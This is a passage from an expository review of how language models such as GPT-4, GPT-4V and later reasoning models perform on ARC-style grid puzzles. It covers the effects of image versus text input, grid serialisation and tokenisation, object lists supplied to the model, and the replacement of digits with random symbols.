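With the fuller prompt, GPT-4 did best on "top and bottom, 2D", where it solved 60% and people solved 95%, and on "above and below", where it solved 50% and people solved 90%. It did worst on "extract objects", with 13% against people's 86%, and "extend to boundary", with 20% against 93%. Small differences between concepts mean little, because a single test input changes a concept's score by more than three points. Raising the temperature to 0.5 moved several concepts' scores up or down by six or seven points but left the total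 unchanged.

The fuller prompt helped with some concepts more than others. It more than doubled GPT-4's scores on "above and below" and "top and bottom, 2D", but its score on "order" did not change, although the new instructions mention sorting. Naming a relevant idea was therefore not enough to make GPT-4 use it. Mitchell and colleagues changed the instructions and added the solved puzzle at the same time, so we can't tell which change produced the gains.

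GPT-4 solved only 27% of the tasks in the "count" group, even though their answers are often a single short row or column. This suggests that writing out large grids was not its main difficulty.

Some of this pattern persists in Qwen3.5-27B. On the new tasks by Mondorf and colleagues, it was again weak on "count" (33%) and "same and different" (36%), and fairly strong on "above and below" (73%). But it solved 81% of "extend to boundary", one of GPT-4's worst groups. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that models are worse at comparing or counting objects than at locating them.

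### GPT-4V with the puzzles as pictures

People looked at pictures while GPT-4 read digits, and some critics said a fair comparison would need a model that could also see the pictures. Mitchell and colleagues tried this with GPT-4V, but only on the 48 minimal tasks, because running all 480 test inputs would have cost too much. They expected GPT-4V to do considerably worse on the rest.

| Solver | Input | Minimal tasks solved |
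|---|---|---|
| People | Pictures | 95% |
| Icecuber | Grids as numbers | 81% |
| GPT-4, temperature 0 | Text | 69% |
| GPT-4, temperature 0.5 | Text | 65% |
| GPT-4V, no solved example | Pictures | 25% |
| GPT-4V, one solved example | Pictures | 23% |

The researchers first tried putting a whole task into one image, then using one image for each input-output pair, and finally using a separate image for every grid. Only the last method led to any correct answers, so they used it.

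GPT-4V couldn't reliably turn a picture of a grid into digits or colour names, so the researchers asked it to describe the output in words and give the grid's dimensions. The answer in the solved example describes the output as containing the same pink object, one cell further to the right, in a 6×6 grid. The researchers scored the accuracy of the description, regardless of whether GPT-4V had stated the right rule.

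This scoring is looser than ARC's, since a solver can answer "the same object, one cell to the right" without having to place each cell. GPT-4V still failed about three quarters of the simplest puzzles in the benchmark. Some of its wrong answers contained details from the solved example, which suggested that the example was confusing it. The researchers then ran the test without the example, through OpenAI's web application, and let GPT-4V comment on each demonstration before it saw the next. It solved 12 tasks this time and 11 before, but only seven tasks in both runs. It solved 16 of the 48 tasks in at least one run, so the exact figures depend somewhat on the procedure, but neither procedure came close to the text results.

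A smaller experiment on ARC itself had a similar outcome. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, gave GPT-4V 50 of the easiest ARC tasks by hand through ChatGPT. GPT-4V described its answers in words, and the researchers rebuilt the grids from those descriptions. It solved two tasks, and on three others it had the right logic but produced the wrong output. Xu and colleagues put each task into a single image. Mitchell and colleagues got no correct answers with that layout in their trials, so a different one might have helped.

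Xu and colleagues also compare GPT-4V, which solved two tasks, with GPT-4, which solved 23, and Meta's LLaMA2-13B, a small text model that solved six. For the two text results, a separate program had already found and listed the objects in each grid. With plain grids, GPT-4 solved 13 tasks and LLaMA2-13B solved none. GPT-4V did much worse than GPT-4, but the comparison doesn't show that it was worse than a far smaller model given the same information.

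Palmarini and Mitchell (2024), in *Abstract Understanding of Core-Knowledge Concepts*, tested GPT-4V with pictures, text, and a mixture of the two on tasks about objects, their movement, their arrangement and small numbers. They conclude that GPT-4V still lacked people's ability to relate different situations through new abstractions. If its only difficulty had been interpreting the pictures, adding the same grids as text should have removed it. Their conclusion fits the earlier text results, in which GPT-4 was given digits instead of pictures and still failed about a third of the minimal tasks.

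### Perception as the bottleneck in later models

Later models improved much faster with text than with pictures. Beger and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, on all 480 test inputs, with one attempt at each. It solved 14.6% as text and none as pictures. The puzzles were harder than the minimal ones, and GPT-4o had to give an exact grid of digits instead of a description, so the result doesn't show that it was worse than GPT-4V at reading images. Even reasoning models that solved 60% to 77% of the puzzles as text solved only 4% to 6% as pictures when they couldn't run code. With code, they did somewhat better, probably because they could use image-processing software to find the cells.

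Beger and colleagues also looked for perceptual mistakes in those models' picture answers, such as the wrong grid size, an object slightly out of place or a colour given the wrong number. They found such mistakes in 49% of the best model's answers and 77% of the worst model's, even when the models could use code.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) describes an attempt to measure perception and reasoning separately. In the first stage, a model describes the images of an ARC-style puzzle in ordinary language. In the second, a model tries to solve the puzzle from the descriptions alone. The researchers conclude that perception is the main obstacle and that failures on such puzzles can be poor evidence of how well a model reasons.

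Perception and abstraction are not cleanly separated here. A description such as "a red bar on the right" already groups cells into an object and ignores everything else about them. Seeing objects is an ability that ARC assumes and ConceptARC tests, so a model given good descriptions has also been given part of the abstraction. Some of what these studies call a failure of perception could equally count as a failure to form the right concepts from what the model sees.

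Pictures can help a model. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) confirms that replacing ARC's text with images lowers scores, but its researchers got better use out of pictures by combining them with text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found pictures better than text in the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. A model given raw digits ran out of moves without succeeding, but with a picture of the same board it needed 12 to 24 moves, about a tenth as many. When the researchers also listed the parts of the board, the count stayed at 12, close to the human baseline of about ten. A move in these games can change a distant part of the board, as when stepping on a switch updates a status display, and such changes may be hard to spot in a long string of digits. The newer model may also see better than GPT-4V did. Either way, the result suggests that the same model can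 look capable or incapable depending on how it receives the grid.

Broader tests of vision show that models' perception remained weak in late 2026. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 items covering 21 visual abilities. For 16% of the items, all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra failed in all three runs. For counting items, the share was 62%. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the abilities, but it trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. Counting and telling colours apart both matter for ARC's grids.

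*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examines 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions about things such as lines of sight, motion and intentions. It attributes 53% of the failures to perception, 41% to inferring things the picture doesn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

These percentages don't carry over directly to ARC. Questions about everyday scenes seldom require discovering an unfamiliar rule, so failures to discover one will be rare. Still, both benchmarks make it plausible that GPT-4V's 25% largely reflects how well it could see the grids. Visual errors can't explain GPT-4's 33% on the text version, where the model had the exact value of every cell.

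### How fair the comparison was

The human figure of 91% and GPT-4's 33% both allow three attempts. Beger and colleagues went back to the human data and found that people were right on their first attempt only 73% of the time. By concept, the first-attempt figures range from 89% on "clean up" to about 60% on "order" and "count". (For "order", the paper gives both 60% and 76%, and the lower figure fits the overall average better.)

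The number of attempts matters most in comparisons with newer models. o3's 77% on one attempt looks clearly worse than people's 91% on three, but it is slightly better than their 73% on one. The number of attempts matters less for GPT-4. Mitchell and colleagues don't give its first-attempt score, but GPT-4o's 14.6% is a rough equivalent. That is 58 points below people's first-attempt score, the same gap as between GPT-4's 33% and people's 91% on three attempts. The models and prompts differ, so the exact match is a coincidence, but allowing three attempts clearly didn't create the gap.

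The researchers also told GPT-4 when its answer was wrong before asking for another. People had the same advantage, since a second attempt implied that the first had failed, but Icecuber submitted its guesses without feedback. Feedback helps most when there are few plausible answers. In one ConceptARC task, the output is a single cell with the colour from the middle of the input. If the input contains three colours, a solver that knows only that the answer must be one of them can always succeed within three guesses by trying each colour.

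Removing inattentive participants raised the human score, and models' careless answers are not removed in the same way. The effect can't have been large enough to change the comparison with GPT-4. If the 67 excluded people had attempted as many puzzles as everyone else and solved none, the average would have fallen from 91% to about 78%. The true fall would have been smaller, because participants had to explain only the puzzles they had solved, so the 55 people with bad explanations must have solved some. The 95% for minimal tasks needs no correction, because Mitchell and colleagues calculated it from all 482 recruits.

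The difference between pictures and text is harder to correct for. People see shapes in pictures at a glance, while GPT-4 did much better with digits than GPT-4V did with images. Comparing each in its better format is a reasonable way to find out what each can do. It is a less reasonable way to test whether they solve the puzzles in the same way, because digits contain patterns that colours don't, and a line of digits breaks up shapes that are visible in a picture. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested people on the text version.

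People also had practice on two warm-up puzzles with unlimited attempts, and they could apply what they learned from each puzzle to the next. GPT-4's fuller prompt, with its instructions and one solved puzzle, gave it something similar to the warm-up, so 33% is a fairer figure for GPT-4 than 19%. But as a frozen model, it could not learn over the session.

The way people entered their answers may also have helped them. Some participants' explanations mention pressing a "Copy" button, which suggests that they could start from the input grid and change only the necessary cells. A language model has to write out every cell. People did best on the "clean up" group, where most of the answer is the unchanged input. o3 beat people's first-attempt score overall but solved only 47% of the "clean up" puzzles even when it could run code, so part of people's lead on such puzzles may come from the editor.

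## How a grid is written as text, and what that does to objects

Serialisation turns the rows and columns of a grid into a single sequence of tokens. The sequence contains every cell, but cells that touch in the grid can end up far apart in the text, and many ARC rules depend on which cells touch.

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 puzzles of one kind when the objects lay along the rows, but only one of 50 when the objects ran down the columns. Newer models do much better, but the way a grid is written still affects their scores.

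### From a grid to a line of tokens

The simplest format uses one token for each cell and one for the line break at the end of each row. In a grid W cells wide, a cell's right-hand neighbour is the next token, but the cell directly below is W + 1 tokens away, after the rest of the row, the line break and the start of the next row.

Many formats also put a delimiter, such as a space or comma, between cells. Each row then takes W cells, W − 1 delimiters and a line break, or 2W tokens. This doubles the distance from a cell to its right-hand neighbour and nearly doubles the distance to the cell below.

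| Format | Right-hand neighbour | Cell below | Cell below, W = 10 | Cell below, W = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per cell | 1 | W + 1 | 11 | 31 |
| Delimiter between cells | 2 | 2W | 20 | 60 |

Writing a grid row by row splits up objects that span several rows. A horizontal bar stays together as one run of tokens, whatever its length, but a vertical bar breaks into single cells. A two-by-two square becomes two pairs of tokens, with nine other tokens between them in a grid ten cells wide and 29 in a grid 30 cells wide.

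A language model can connect two cells even when they are far apart in the text, because it can draw on any earlier token when it processes the current one. But nothing in the text marks which earlier token was directly above. *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) describes the model as having to reconstruct the vertical relations. To do so, it has to keep track of the grid's width, which can change within a task. If one demonstration is 10 cells wide and the test input is 15, the cell directly below comes 11 tokens later in the first grid and 16 tokens later in the second.

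The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may also merge the digits of neighbouring cells into one token. GPT-4's tokeniser groups up to three digits at a time, so it splits the row 0001000000 into 000, 100, 000 and 0. If the blue cell, written as 1, moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0000100000, which splits into 000, 010, 000 and 0. A person sees the same cell in a new place, but the model receives a different token. It must have learned in training that 100 and 010 each contain a single 1, and where that 1 is.

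Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted their format to each model's tokeniser. LLaMA's tokeniser gives every digit its own token, so they wrote the digits without spaces. The GPT-3 tokeniser has a token for a space followed by a digit, so for that model they put a space before every cell. They found no way to get exactly one token per cell with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they let the digits merge. A delimiter would have kept the digits apart but made the text much longer.

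*Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes an ARC solver whose developers cut the model's vocabulary down to a small set of tokens, so that digits cannot merge, and then fine-tuned the model on the new format. Someone testing a frozen commercial model can't make these changes.

### Fifty easy tasks in four formats

Xu and colleagues measured how much the format matters for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They chose 50 tasks that ARGA, an earlier solver by some of the same researchers, had solved. ARGA searches through combinations of only 15 operations, so these tasks are easy in the sense that a simple search program can solve them.

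The colours were written as digits or as words, with different delimiters. One prompt contained only instructions and the task. The other added two simple puzzles with step-by-step solutions, to get the model to reason in the same way. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 50.

| Cell written as | Delimiter | GPT-3.5, instructions only | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-3.5, solved examples | GPT-4, solved examples |
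|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | None | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Digit | Vertical bar | 4 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Colour word | Comma | 3 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Colour word | Vertical bar | 4 | 8 | 2 | 13 |

GPT-4 did worst with digits and no delimiter, the only format in which adjacent digits can merge into one token. With the plain prompt, putting a vertical bar between the digits raised its score from 5 to 11. Merging is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the researchers didn't test it. GPT-4 did about as well with colour words as with separated digits, so the digits' arithmetic meaning probably didn't hurt it much on these tasks. GPT-3.5 solved between two and five tasks in every condition, too few to show an effect of format.

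Even with the best format, GPT-4 solved only 13 of the 50 tasks. With colour words and vertical bars, it solved 81 of the 400 public training tasks (20%) and 35 of 149 tasks in Mini-ARC (23%), a collection of ARC-like puzzles on five-by-five grids. In these grids, vertical neighbours are at most about ten tokens apart, so GPT-4's low score on Mini-ARC suggests that long distances between tokens were not its only problem.

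Xu and colleagues also looked for features of a task that predict whether GPT-4 solves it. GPT-4 was less likely to solve a task if the test input had many coloured cells, which they took as a sign that additional objects made tasks harder. But it was more likely to solve a task if the demonstrations had many coloured cells. The two counts are usually correlated, so their separate effects are hard to interpret. Their statistical model also identified only 31% of the tasks that GPT-4 had solved.

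### The same puzzle on its side

The rotation test is much stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues took three ARC tasks whose objects lie clearly along rows or columns, such as one in which red objects move until they touch blue ones. They then generated 50 horizontal and 50 vertical puzzles for each rule, calling the rules Fill, Move and Pile.

GPT-4 solved 46 of the 50 horizontal Fill puzzles but one of the 50 vertical ones. It solved 12 horizontal Move puzzles and 32 horizontal Pile puzzles, but no vertical ones of either type. GPT-3.5 never solved more than two of 50 in either direction, and Meta's LLaMA-2 models solved none.

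Turning a puzzle by 90 degrees changes only the order in which its cells appear in the text, not its rule, its colours or the number of cells. The drop from 46 to 1 therefore can't be due to the difficulty of the rule. GPT-4 failed to treat an object's cells as a single object when they were not consecutive in the text.

GPT-4 may have solved the horizontal puzzles without recognizing objects, because a solver can treat each row as a separate string when every object lies within one row. Either way, its success did not carry over to the vertical puzzles.

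Someone looking at the pictures would hardly notice the difference between the two versions, but GPT-4 did not see the pictures. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* prints one ARC-style puzzle both as a picture and as lists of digits, and observes that people also find the digits far harder, though it does not measure this.

One remedy is to give the model a transposed copy of the puzzle as well. Transposing a grid turns its columns into rows, so a vertical bar becomes an unbroken run of tokens. The solver can then transpose the answer back. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave models transposed and rotated copies of each task and allowed three guesses. GPT-4's score rose from 59 to 85 on the 400 training tasks and from 15 to 32 on the 400 harder evaluation tasks. Some of the gain must come from having three guesses instead of one, and the published scores don't separate the two effects.

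### Puzzles with only one row

Xu and colleagues also built a one-dimensional benchmark, 1D-ARC, which has 18 types of task based on ARC's rules and 50 tasks of each type. Each grid is a single row, so every object is an unbroken run of cells. In some types, a block moves one, two or three cells, or until it touches another block. In others, the solver recolours blocks according to their length or removes stray cells.

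On 1D-ARC, GPT-4 solved 374 of the 900 tasks (42%) and GPT-3.5 solved 141 (16%). GPT-4's score is clearly higher than its 26% on the 50 ARC tasks. But the rules in 1D-ARC are also simpler, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with objects.

GPT-4 still failed more than half of these tasks even though no object was split. The scores by type suggest that it had trouble with exact counts. It solved 33 of 50 tasks in which a block moves by one cell, but only 13 when the block moves by two cells and 12 when it moves by three. To move a block three cells to the right, GPT-4 had to write exactly three more black cells before it and three fewer after it, in long runs of identical tokens. It also solved only 14 tasks that require recolouring blocks by size, which again depends on counting cells.

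A program with the right operations can solve most of these tasks. A hand-built solver in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) solves 83.1% of 1D-ARC. Most of its failures are on task types that need an operation it lacks, such as reflection.

### Listing the objects for the model

If GPT-4's problem was finding objects in the text, giving it the objects should help. To do this, Xu and colleagues used the first part of ARGA, which turns a grid into a graph. Each node is an object, and each edge is a relation between two objects. The researchers wrote the nodes as text, with attributes such as each object's colour, size and position.

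In the puzzle from the first section, where a green square moves down one row, the list for the test input would have one entry, giving the object's color (green), its size (four), and the row and column numbers of its cells. Moving the square down one row then means adding one to each row number, whatever the width of the grid.

On the 50 ARC tasks, GPT-4's best score rose from 13 to 23 with a list of objects in JSON, a standard format for structured data. With the list in a looser descriptive format, it scored 20. Adding the relations between objects lowered the JSON score to 16 and the descriptive score to 12. Xu and colleagues suggest that the additional information overwhelmed the model. On all 400 training tasks, GPT-4's score rose from 81 to 97, and on Mini-ARC it rose from 35 to 45 of 149.

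The gap between horizontal and vertical puzzles almost disappeared. GPT-4 now solved 48 horizontal and 49 vertical Fill puzzles, 21 and 20 Move puzzles, and 42 and 37 Pile puzzles. This is good evidence that token order had caused the gap. But GPT-4 still failed more than half of the Move puzzles in both directions, so finding the objects was not the only difficulty in those puzzles.

The object lists also doubled GPT-4's total on 1D-ARC, although the gains varied widely between types. The table gives the number solved out of 50.

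| 1D-ARC task type | GPT-4, plain row | GPT-4, object list |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 33 | 50 |
| Move 2 | 13 | 50 |
| Move 3 | 12 | 49 |
| Move dynamic | 11 | 37 |
| Move 2 towards | 17 | 50 |
| Fill | 33 | 49 |
| Padded fill | 13 | 44 |
| Hollow | 28 | 48 |
| Flip | 35 | 50 |
| Mirror | 10 | 13 |
| Denoise | 18 | 48 |
| Denoise, multicolour | 30 | 50 |
| Pattern copy | 18 | 45 |
| Pattern copy, multicolour | 19 | 47 |
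| Recolour by odd or even | 16 | 13 |
| Recolour by size | 14 | 40 |
| Recolour by size comparison | 10 | 28 |
| Scaling | 44 | 46 |
| All types (of 900) | 374 | 757 |

Some of the largest gains are on types where the list supplies a number that GPT-4 would otherwise have had to count. To move a block by three cells, for example, it only has to add three to the block's coordinates. The lists did not help when GPT-4 had to recolour blocks by whether their length was odd or even. It was given each block's size and still solved only 13 of 50. It probably did not find the rule, and trouble identifying objects can't explain that.

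### Whether GPT-4's explanations were right

Xu and colleagues also checked the reasoning that GPT-4 gave for the ARC tasks it had solved. The reasoning was correct for only three of the 13 tasks it solved with plain grids, compared with 20 of the 23 it solved with object lists.

Without the object lists, GPT-4 gave no explanation for seven of the 13 tasks, even though the prompt contained worked examples. Three of its six explanations were wrong. With the object lists, it explained every answer, and the share of correct explanations rose from half to 87%.

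In one task, a green object moves one cell towards a yellow object. When given the plain grid, GPT-4 produced the right output grid but wrongly described the green object as moving down and the yellow object as moving up. When given the object list, it described the green object as moving one cell towards the yellow one.

The researchers judged the explanations by hand and were sometimes generous. For one task, they accepted two directions of movement from GPT-4, "down" when it was given the plain grid and "to the right" when it was given the object list. In the second case, GPT-4 may have confused row and column numbers but still added one to the correct number.

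### How much of the abstracting ARGA had done

The main objection to the object lists is that ARGA did part of the abstracting. A grid can be divided into objects in more than one way. Cells of different colours may or may not belong together, and a black area may be background in one task and an object in another. ARGA has a set of hand-designed methods for dividing a grid, and for each task Xu and colleagues used the "best-fit" method, the one ARGA selected as best for producing the solution.

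A program can compare the methods on the demonstrations alone, so this doesn't mean that the test answer leaked. But deciding which parts of a grid matter is often a large part of solving an ARC puzzle, and GPT-4 didn't have to make that decision.

GPT-4's explanations show how much this could help. In one task, the solver has to turn the black cells inside a red shape blue. Given the plain grid, GPT-4 stated that rule, but given the object list, it said only that objects of colour 0 (black) become colour 1 (blue). The shorter rule works only if the list includes the enclosed black cells as an object and omits the black background. ARGA must therefore have separated inside from outside, one of ConceptARC's concepts, before GPT-4 saw the puzzle.

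The choice of tasks also favoured the object lists. ARGA had already solved all 50 tasks by itself, so it did better on them alone than GPT-4 did with its help. The 50 tasks appear to belong to the 400 training tasks. If so, and if the researchers counted the same answers in both totals, GPT-4 solved only six more of the other 350 tasks with the object lists, 74 instead of 68. In that case, the lists added 20 percentage points on the 50 tasks and less than two on the rest.

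The objection doesn't make GPT-4's part trivial. ARGA alone solved 49 of the 400 training tasks when Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tested it, while GPT-4 with object lists solved 97. The objection is also weaker for 1D-ARC, because there are fewer plausible ways to divide a single row into objects.

Later studies tried to supply objects without any hint about the solution. In the two-stage experiment of *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, the model that described the images saw only one at a time, so its descriptions can't reveal which features change between input and output. Models still did better with these descriptions than with the images alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker model solved the puzzles, the weaker model nearly matched the strong one working alone. Based on a reading of the models' reasoning, the paper also attributes about 80% of the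 failures to misperceived objects. These models read pictures instead of digits, so the exact figures don't apply to GPT-4, but the experiment shows that a description of objects can help even when it isn't tailored to the solution.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes software for the ARC-AGI-3 games that computes facts about a grid, such as which cells are connected and which areas are enclosed. These facts remained correct on all 23 games that the developer had not used when building the software. The software also predicts each object's role, such as which one the player controls, but these predictions were right only 6% to 50% of the time. A fixed program can thus list candidate objects reliably, but the solver still has to find out which ones matter.

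### Several views of one grid

A solver can try many ways of dividing a grid instead of choosing one in advance. In *Large Language Model (LLM) as a System of Multiple Expert Agents*, Tan and Motani (2023) gave GPT-4 several views of the same grid. The Grid View is the whole grid with letters in place of digits, the Object View lists groups of connected cells, and the Pixel View gives the coordinates of every cell. The letters were meant to keep GPT-4 from treating the colours as numbers, but Beger and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 does worse when symbols replace the digits.

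The ten types of Object View differ, for example, in whether an object can have several colours and whether cells that touch only at a corner belong to the same object. Using each type with and without the Pixel View gave 20 versions of the prompt, and Tan and Motani ran each version three times. GPT-4 wrote a Python program using a set of ready-made functions, instead of writing the output grid directly, and received feedback for up to three rounds if the program failed on the demonstrations. Programs that reproduced the demonstrations were then run on the test input, with at most three tries.

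This system solved 50 of 111 tasks (45%). It tries every object view and uses the demonstrations to choose among them, so much of the objection to ARGA's best-fit choice does not apply to it. The score is not comparable with Xu and colleagues' figures because the 111 tasks were only the training tasks that fit in 3,000 tokens, and short tasks have small grids. Tan and Motani also designed the ready-made functions after studying the first 50 training tasks, so some human abstraction went into them.

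GPT-4 described the rule correctly but wrote a faulty program for only eight of the 61 unsolved tasks. For the other 53, it did not describe the rule correctly, even with several views to choose from. It had particular trouble with continuing lines, especially diagonal ones, and with symmetry. None of the three views represents those relations directly. Tan and Motani propose adding views for them, which would again move part of the work from the model to the people who design its input.

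### Newer models

Models after GPT-4 still made errors of this kind for some time. In an example from *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, GPT-4o had to keep only the large connected blocks of colour. From the digits, it concluded that the rule was to choose the most frequent number, which ignores where the cells are. It found the right rule when it was given the demonstrations as pictures.

*LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, which Bober-Irizar published as anokas in December 2024, sorts the tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3 did well on small tasks but badly on those with more than about 512 cells. For o3-preview the limit was nearer 4,096 cells. Most ARC tasks have around 1,000 cells, so part of o3's jump in score may reflect its ability to work with larger grids. People's success rates did not depend on task size.

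To separate size from difficulty, he doubled every row and column of 39 tasks that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had solved. Each cell became a two-by-two block, and the puzzle remained about as easy for a person, but o1-mini solved only eight (21%) of the enlarged versions. Random variation accounts for little of that drop. The 39 tasks came from 57 that o1-mini had solved in an earlier test, and it had solved 68% of those 57 again.

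The enlarged tasks were harder for o1-mini in two ways. Vertical neighbours were twice as far apart in the text, and the answer had four times as many cells to write without a mistake. The experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Bober-Irizar noticed that even o3 sometimes seemed to have the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

Training on the task doesn't necessarily remove the effect of size. In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with nine billion weights to transpose matrices (swap their rows and columns). They trained it separately on each size, and it got 92.7% of 12×12 matrices exactly right but 0.8% of 20×20 matrices. A related model that read the matrices as images still got 90.8% right at the larger size. An image of the flattened text did worse than the text itself, so the benefit came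 from the two-dimensional layout, not from using images as such. These models were small and not frozen, so the results are weak evidence of what a large reasoning model can do with the same text.

Larger models remain sensitive to details of the format. Wen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, the same grids in four text formats and five image sizes and asked it to describe them. In one grid with five isolated cells, it located all five when spaces separated the digits, but placed one a column too far to the right when each row was an unbroken string. They used only five grids, so this shows the kind of error a format can cause but not how often it occurs.

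*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that combines GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compares nine text formats for it. Separating cells with commas worked best. Most of the other formats lowered performance by around 10%, which is far less than the difference between GPT-4's best and worst formats in 2023.

Two compact formats did much worse. One lists only the coordinates of the coloured cells, and the other uses a separate map of zeros and ones. Land attributes this to models' difficulty in producing such formats. A coordinate list resembles the Pixel View that Tan and Motani gave GPT-4. Like the object lists, it replaces the grid with positions, but it does not group cells into objects. Still, the models Land tested did better with the whole grid, which suggests that they could recover much of its layout from the text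 themselves.

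## Completing patterns in unfamiliar symbols

Researchers can change the symbols that stand for ARC's colours without changing the grid's layout. The colours are arbitrary labels, so a solver that has found a rule such as "move the shape down one row" should do as well with question marks and ampersands as with digits. But language models do worse when the symbols change. In 2023, an OpenAI model lost about half of its ARC score when researchers replaced the digits with randomly chosen tokens. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, lost a little under a fifth of its score in a preliminary test with punctuation marks.

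### Completing a pattern and stating a rule

Pattern completion means continuing a sequence so that it fits the regularities already in it. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) uses this idea to explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. The prompt contains several short sequences that follow one pattern, then the start of another sequence. The most likely continuation usually completes the pattern, so a model that predicts likely text usually gives the right answer. An ARC prompt has the same form, ending with a test input whose output the model must write.

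Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, illustrate this with a short puzzle. With different digits, it looks like this:

```
4 1 7, 1 4; 8 2 5, 2 8; 3 9 6, 9 3; 5 7 2,
```

The right continuation is 7 5. The rule swaps the first two items and drops the third, and it applies to any three items, including ones that never appeared in the examples. A model could also answer "7 5" using learned patterns that work only for digits, so a correct answer doesn't show that it has the general rule.

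Changing the symbols tests how generally a model applies a rule without asking it to state the rule. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) explains when this test is valid. Some rules depend only on how tokens are arranged, such as "give the token that came after this one last time", and still hold under any consistent relabelling. Other tasks depend on a fixed relation between particular symbols, such as alphabetical order, and a relabelling that breaks this relation changes the task.

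Most ARC rules seem to be of the first kind, but colours matter in many of them. When recolouring puzzles to train *TraceViT* (2026), a model that learns from step-by-step ARC solutions, its developers had to keep at least one colour fixed in 324 of 500 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and they ruled out recolouring in 80. For example, a grey line might always mark an axis. Replacing colours with unfamiliar symbols is less of a problem if the mapping stays the same throughout a puzzle, because the demonstrations then still show which symbol marks the axis. However, the solver loses the convention that 0 usually means an empty cell in a grid of digits, because a replacement such as an exclamation mark doesn't suggest emptiness.

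### ARC with randomly chosen tokens

Mirchandani and colleagues tested whether a language model could continue patterns that have nothing to do with language, such as a robot's movements recorded as numbers. One of their tests was ARC. They put each task in a prompt, with the grids written as digits, and did no training for the main results.

The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, solved 85 of the 800 public tasks (10.6%). GPT-4 solved 77, Google's PaLM 42 and the older text-davinci-001 only 11. A brute-force search over hand-written grid operations had solved 130. According to *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a paper on deep learning for ARC, the best score on the harder public evaluation set was 6.75%, or 27 of 400 tasks, so the other 58 solved tasks must have come from the easier training set.

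The researchers then replaced the ten digits with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. In one alphabet, 8 became "falls", 7 became "Ul" and 9 became "Chev". Each digit kept the same token throughout a puzzle, so the pattern was intact. Over five random alphabets, text-davinci-003 solved 44 tasks on average, give or take six.

Those 44 tasks are the best evidence that frozen models of that period could recognise patterns in ARC grids. Parts of ARC were probably in the training data, but the model can't have memorised the solutions in an alphabet the researchers had just made up, so it had to work from the arrangement of the tokens in the prompt. The other half of the score is harder to interpret, because the model may have remembered some tasks as digits, or it may have made more mistakes when writing unfamiliar tokens.

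### Tests on generated sequences

Mirchandani and colleagues also built a test that can't have been in any training data. A program generates random sequences and changes them with simple operations, such as reversing the sequence, swapping two items or repeating a part. The prompt contains input-output examples, and the model has to transform a new sequence in the same way. Longer sequences and more operations make the task harder. With no operations, the model only has to copy the input.

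text-davinci-003 averaged 75% with numbers and 58% with random tokens. Even text-ada-001, the smallest model they tested, averaged 39% with numbers. These averages look better than they should, because six of the 21 combinations of length and difficulty require only copying. The table gives some of text-davinci-003's results for separate combinations.

| Tokens in the sequence | Operations | Numbers | Random tokens |
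|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (copy) | 100% | 92% |
| 8 | 1 | 99% | 82% |
| 8 | 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 32 | None (copy) | 100% | 83% |
| 32 | 1 | 74% | 40% |
| 32 | 3 | 32% | 13% |

Part of the fall from 85 to 44 ARC tasks solved probably comes from trouble reproducing unfamiliar tokens. With random tokens, the model failed 17% of the time when it only had to copy a 32-token sequence, and most ARC grids are longer than that. But the unfamiliar tokens also seem to have made the patterns harder to find. On eight-token sequences, they lowered accuracy by 12 points for copying and by 33 points when the model had to work out three operations.

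For comparison, the researchers ran DreamCoder, which searches for a program that fits the examples. On sequences of 32 tokens with three operations, it solved 41% when given the exact operations behind the puzzles and 6% when given general-purpose list operations. text-davinci-003 solved 32% with numbers and 13% with random tokens, without being told any operations. DreamCoder had a time limit and would have solved more with longer searches, so the comparison mainly shows that these puzzles are not trivial.

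In another experiment, the researchers tested a version of PaLM with eight billion weights on invented tokens. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and the researchers generated new lists at random with about the same average and spread as the real ones. The puzzles were as simple as working out that 7 8 8 should give 7. The model did about as well with the invented tokens as with real ones, but worse when the researchers doubled the spread. So for very simple patterns, the model did not need to have been trained on the symbols.

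*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* concludes from these and similar results that frozen models have some ability to recognise patterns but struggle with the abstraction that ARC requires. The claim about recognition is well supported, but the one about abstraction rests on the low ARC scores, which also reflect the problems with layout and split objects that Xu and colleagues found.

### GPT-5.2 with signs instead of digits

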